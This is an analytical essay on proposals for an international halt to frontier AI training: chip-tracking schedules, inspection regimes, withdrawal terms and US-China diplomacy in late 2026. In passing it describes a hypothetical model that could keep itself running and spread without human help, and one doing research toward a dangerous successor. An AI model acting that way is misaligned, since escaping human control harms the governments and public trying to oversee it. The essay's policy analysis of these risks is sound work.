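In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and marks which ones cause or worsen others. One causal chain begins with untracked chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train and a government has hidden 1,000 H100s. Training it on those chips would take more than three years at the speed assumed above. If efficiency triples in each of the next two years, a run started after that on the same chips would take about four months.

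Other governments would then want to monitor clusters that were previously too small to matter. That would mean more inspections, some at military sites, and Barnett thinks major powers may find such intrusion unacceptable. If they refuse inspection, even more chips would go untracked.

His table connects refusal directly to untracked chips and to distributed training, in which many small sites share one training run. The table doesn't connect refusal directly to efficiency gains, but that link follows from his argument that better methods force governments to monitor smaller clusters. He doesn't estimate how strong any of the connections are, so the table is better for finding weak points than for predicting when control would fail.

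Barnett calls refusal of inspection reversible, since a government can change its mind. He considers it almost impossible to reverse:

- gains in efficiency, or new approaches that need far less training compute
- the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of a model that can keep itself running and spread without human help.

A refusal of only a few years could therefore do permanent damage if someone trained a dangerous model in that time. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could do much of the research needed to build a dangerous successor.

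This is also why he would restrict training rather than rely on controlling inference. A model takes far fewer chips to run than to train, it is easy to copy, and its owner can't prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, along with saved intermediate versions. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch even the small clusters that could run it.

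### What rivals could verify

New chips are the easiest input to check because few factories make them. Existing chips are harder to check, and the difficulty depends on how many are in one place. Scher and colleagues propose a schedule for finding existing chips.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
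| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot the two largest kinds of cluster by their size, heat and power lines. For smaller clusters, authorities would depend more on sales records, interviews, informers and visits. Except for the very largest clusters, the schedule roughly matches the time a banned run would take. On this schedule, the draft's 120-day deadline for declaring every cluster above the limit is unrealistic for the smallest ones.

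Smuggled chips are a particular problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. If the true number were 100,000 and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 could finish a banned training run in 12 days once somebody had gathered them in one place. A run just above the limit wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, because the limit includes a safety margin, but better training methods would use up that margin.

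Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require operators to connect chips with slow cables. They could also rerun some of an operator's declared jobs and compare the results. At first, inspectors would have to be on site, since secure monitoring built into the chips might take two to five years to develop.

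The draft sets no limit on data. Developers would have to show inspectors their code and training data before a monitored run, but this wouldn't uncover a hidden dataset. Restrictions on research are the hardest to verify. Even with the 28 mechanisms Scher later listed, a government could probably hide a small group working on ordinary computers.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without new technology. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading companies, with access to messages, code and records of chip use. This would let them check compliance with detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing research by themselves. Governments would compare chip sales with declared inventories to detect projects outside those companies.

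One objection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that spies and departing employees already carry these secrets abroad. That may be true, but giving a rival all of them at once is worse than losing some, especially if the slowdown later collapses. American and Soviet negotiators set a precedent when they agreed to inspections of each other's nuclear weapons sites despite deep distrust, although a warhead count reveals less about how to build a warhead than a company's code reveals about how to build a model.

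### How an agreement might end

The draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and governments can prevent misuse. The United States and China would both have to approve, so either could prolong the halt.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country that leaves to build advanced AI is the least likely to comply. If it kept 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each power disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

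*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when to relax the limits. If members couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. None of the eight international agreements Finke reviewed specifies what would have to be achieved for it to end.

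A fixed term is easy to verify and might persuade more governments to sign. But Finke acknowledges that developers could spend the time preparing to race when it expires. He also assumes that the agreement would limit only training compute, which he says would not stop progress. If training efficiency tripled every year, the largest legal run after five years would achieve as much as a run with 243 times the compute at the start. The draft's research restrictions might therefore be even more necessary in his shorter agreement.

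### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A halt would also delay the benefits that more capable models might bring, for instance in medicine. Scher and colleagues accept this delay and point out that existing models and specialised systems would remain available. That reply is convincing for today's uses of AI but not for benefits that require more general ability. Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on the risk. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, or expects alignment research to succeed within a few years, has little reason to accept a halt that might last decades.

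The agreement could also help authoritarian governments, since it centralises chips and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They are right that a company could gain dangerous power, but the proposed council would have little accountability. The United States and China could amend the agreement without other members' consent, and the draft permits attacks on countries that never signed. Adding seats to the council would make it fairer but make decisions harder to reach.

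### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

Neither government is close to accepting such an agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The article adds that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

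China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, but neither commits it to a slowdown. An agreement could draw on China's experience of regulating AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, notes that China already requires developers to register and test models, and that this hasn't dramatically slowed innovation. Carnegie favours sharing tests and safeguards, which would be much easier to negotiate than a halt. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, argued before the September meeting that AI control needed more time to catch up with AI capabilities, and that the two countries could help create that time.

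Scher and colleagues expected political resistance, so they sketched a path that starts with joint declarations, information sharing and secure communication channels. Limits on training would come only after the two powers had tested ways to verify them. The dialogue and the incident channel are early steps on that path.

AI Frontiers argues that mass unemployment or a serious attack could quickly change both governments' minds. If they still refused, it suggests, either could slow the other by restricting exports or sabotaging chip suppliers and training runs. But it warns that this would be a dangerous substitute for an agreement, because retaliatory sabotage could grow into a wider conflict.

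The United States now restricts even renting AI chips to Chinese companies, but under the draft, China could normally buy them from other members. To join, the United States would therefore also have to give up much of its power to deny China compute, in exchange for the right to inspect how China uses it.
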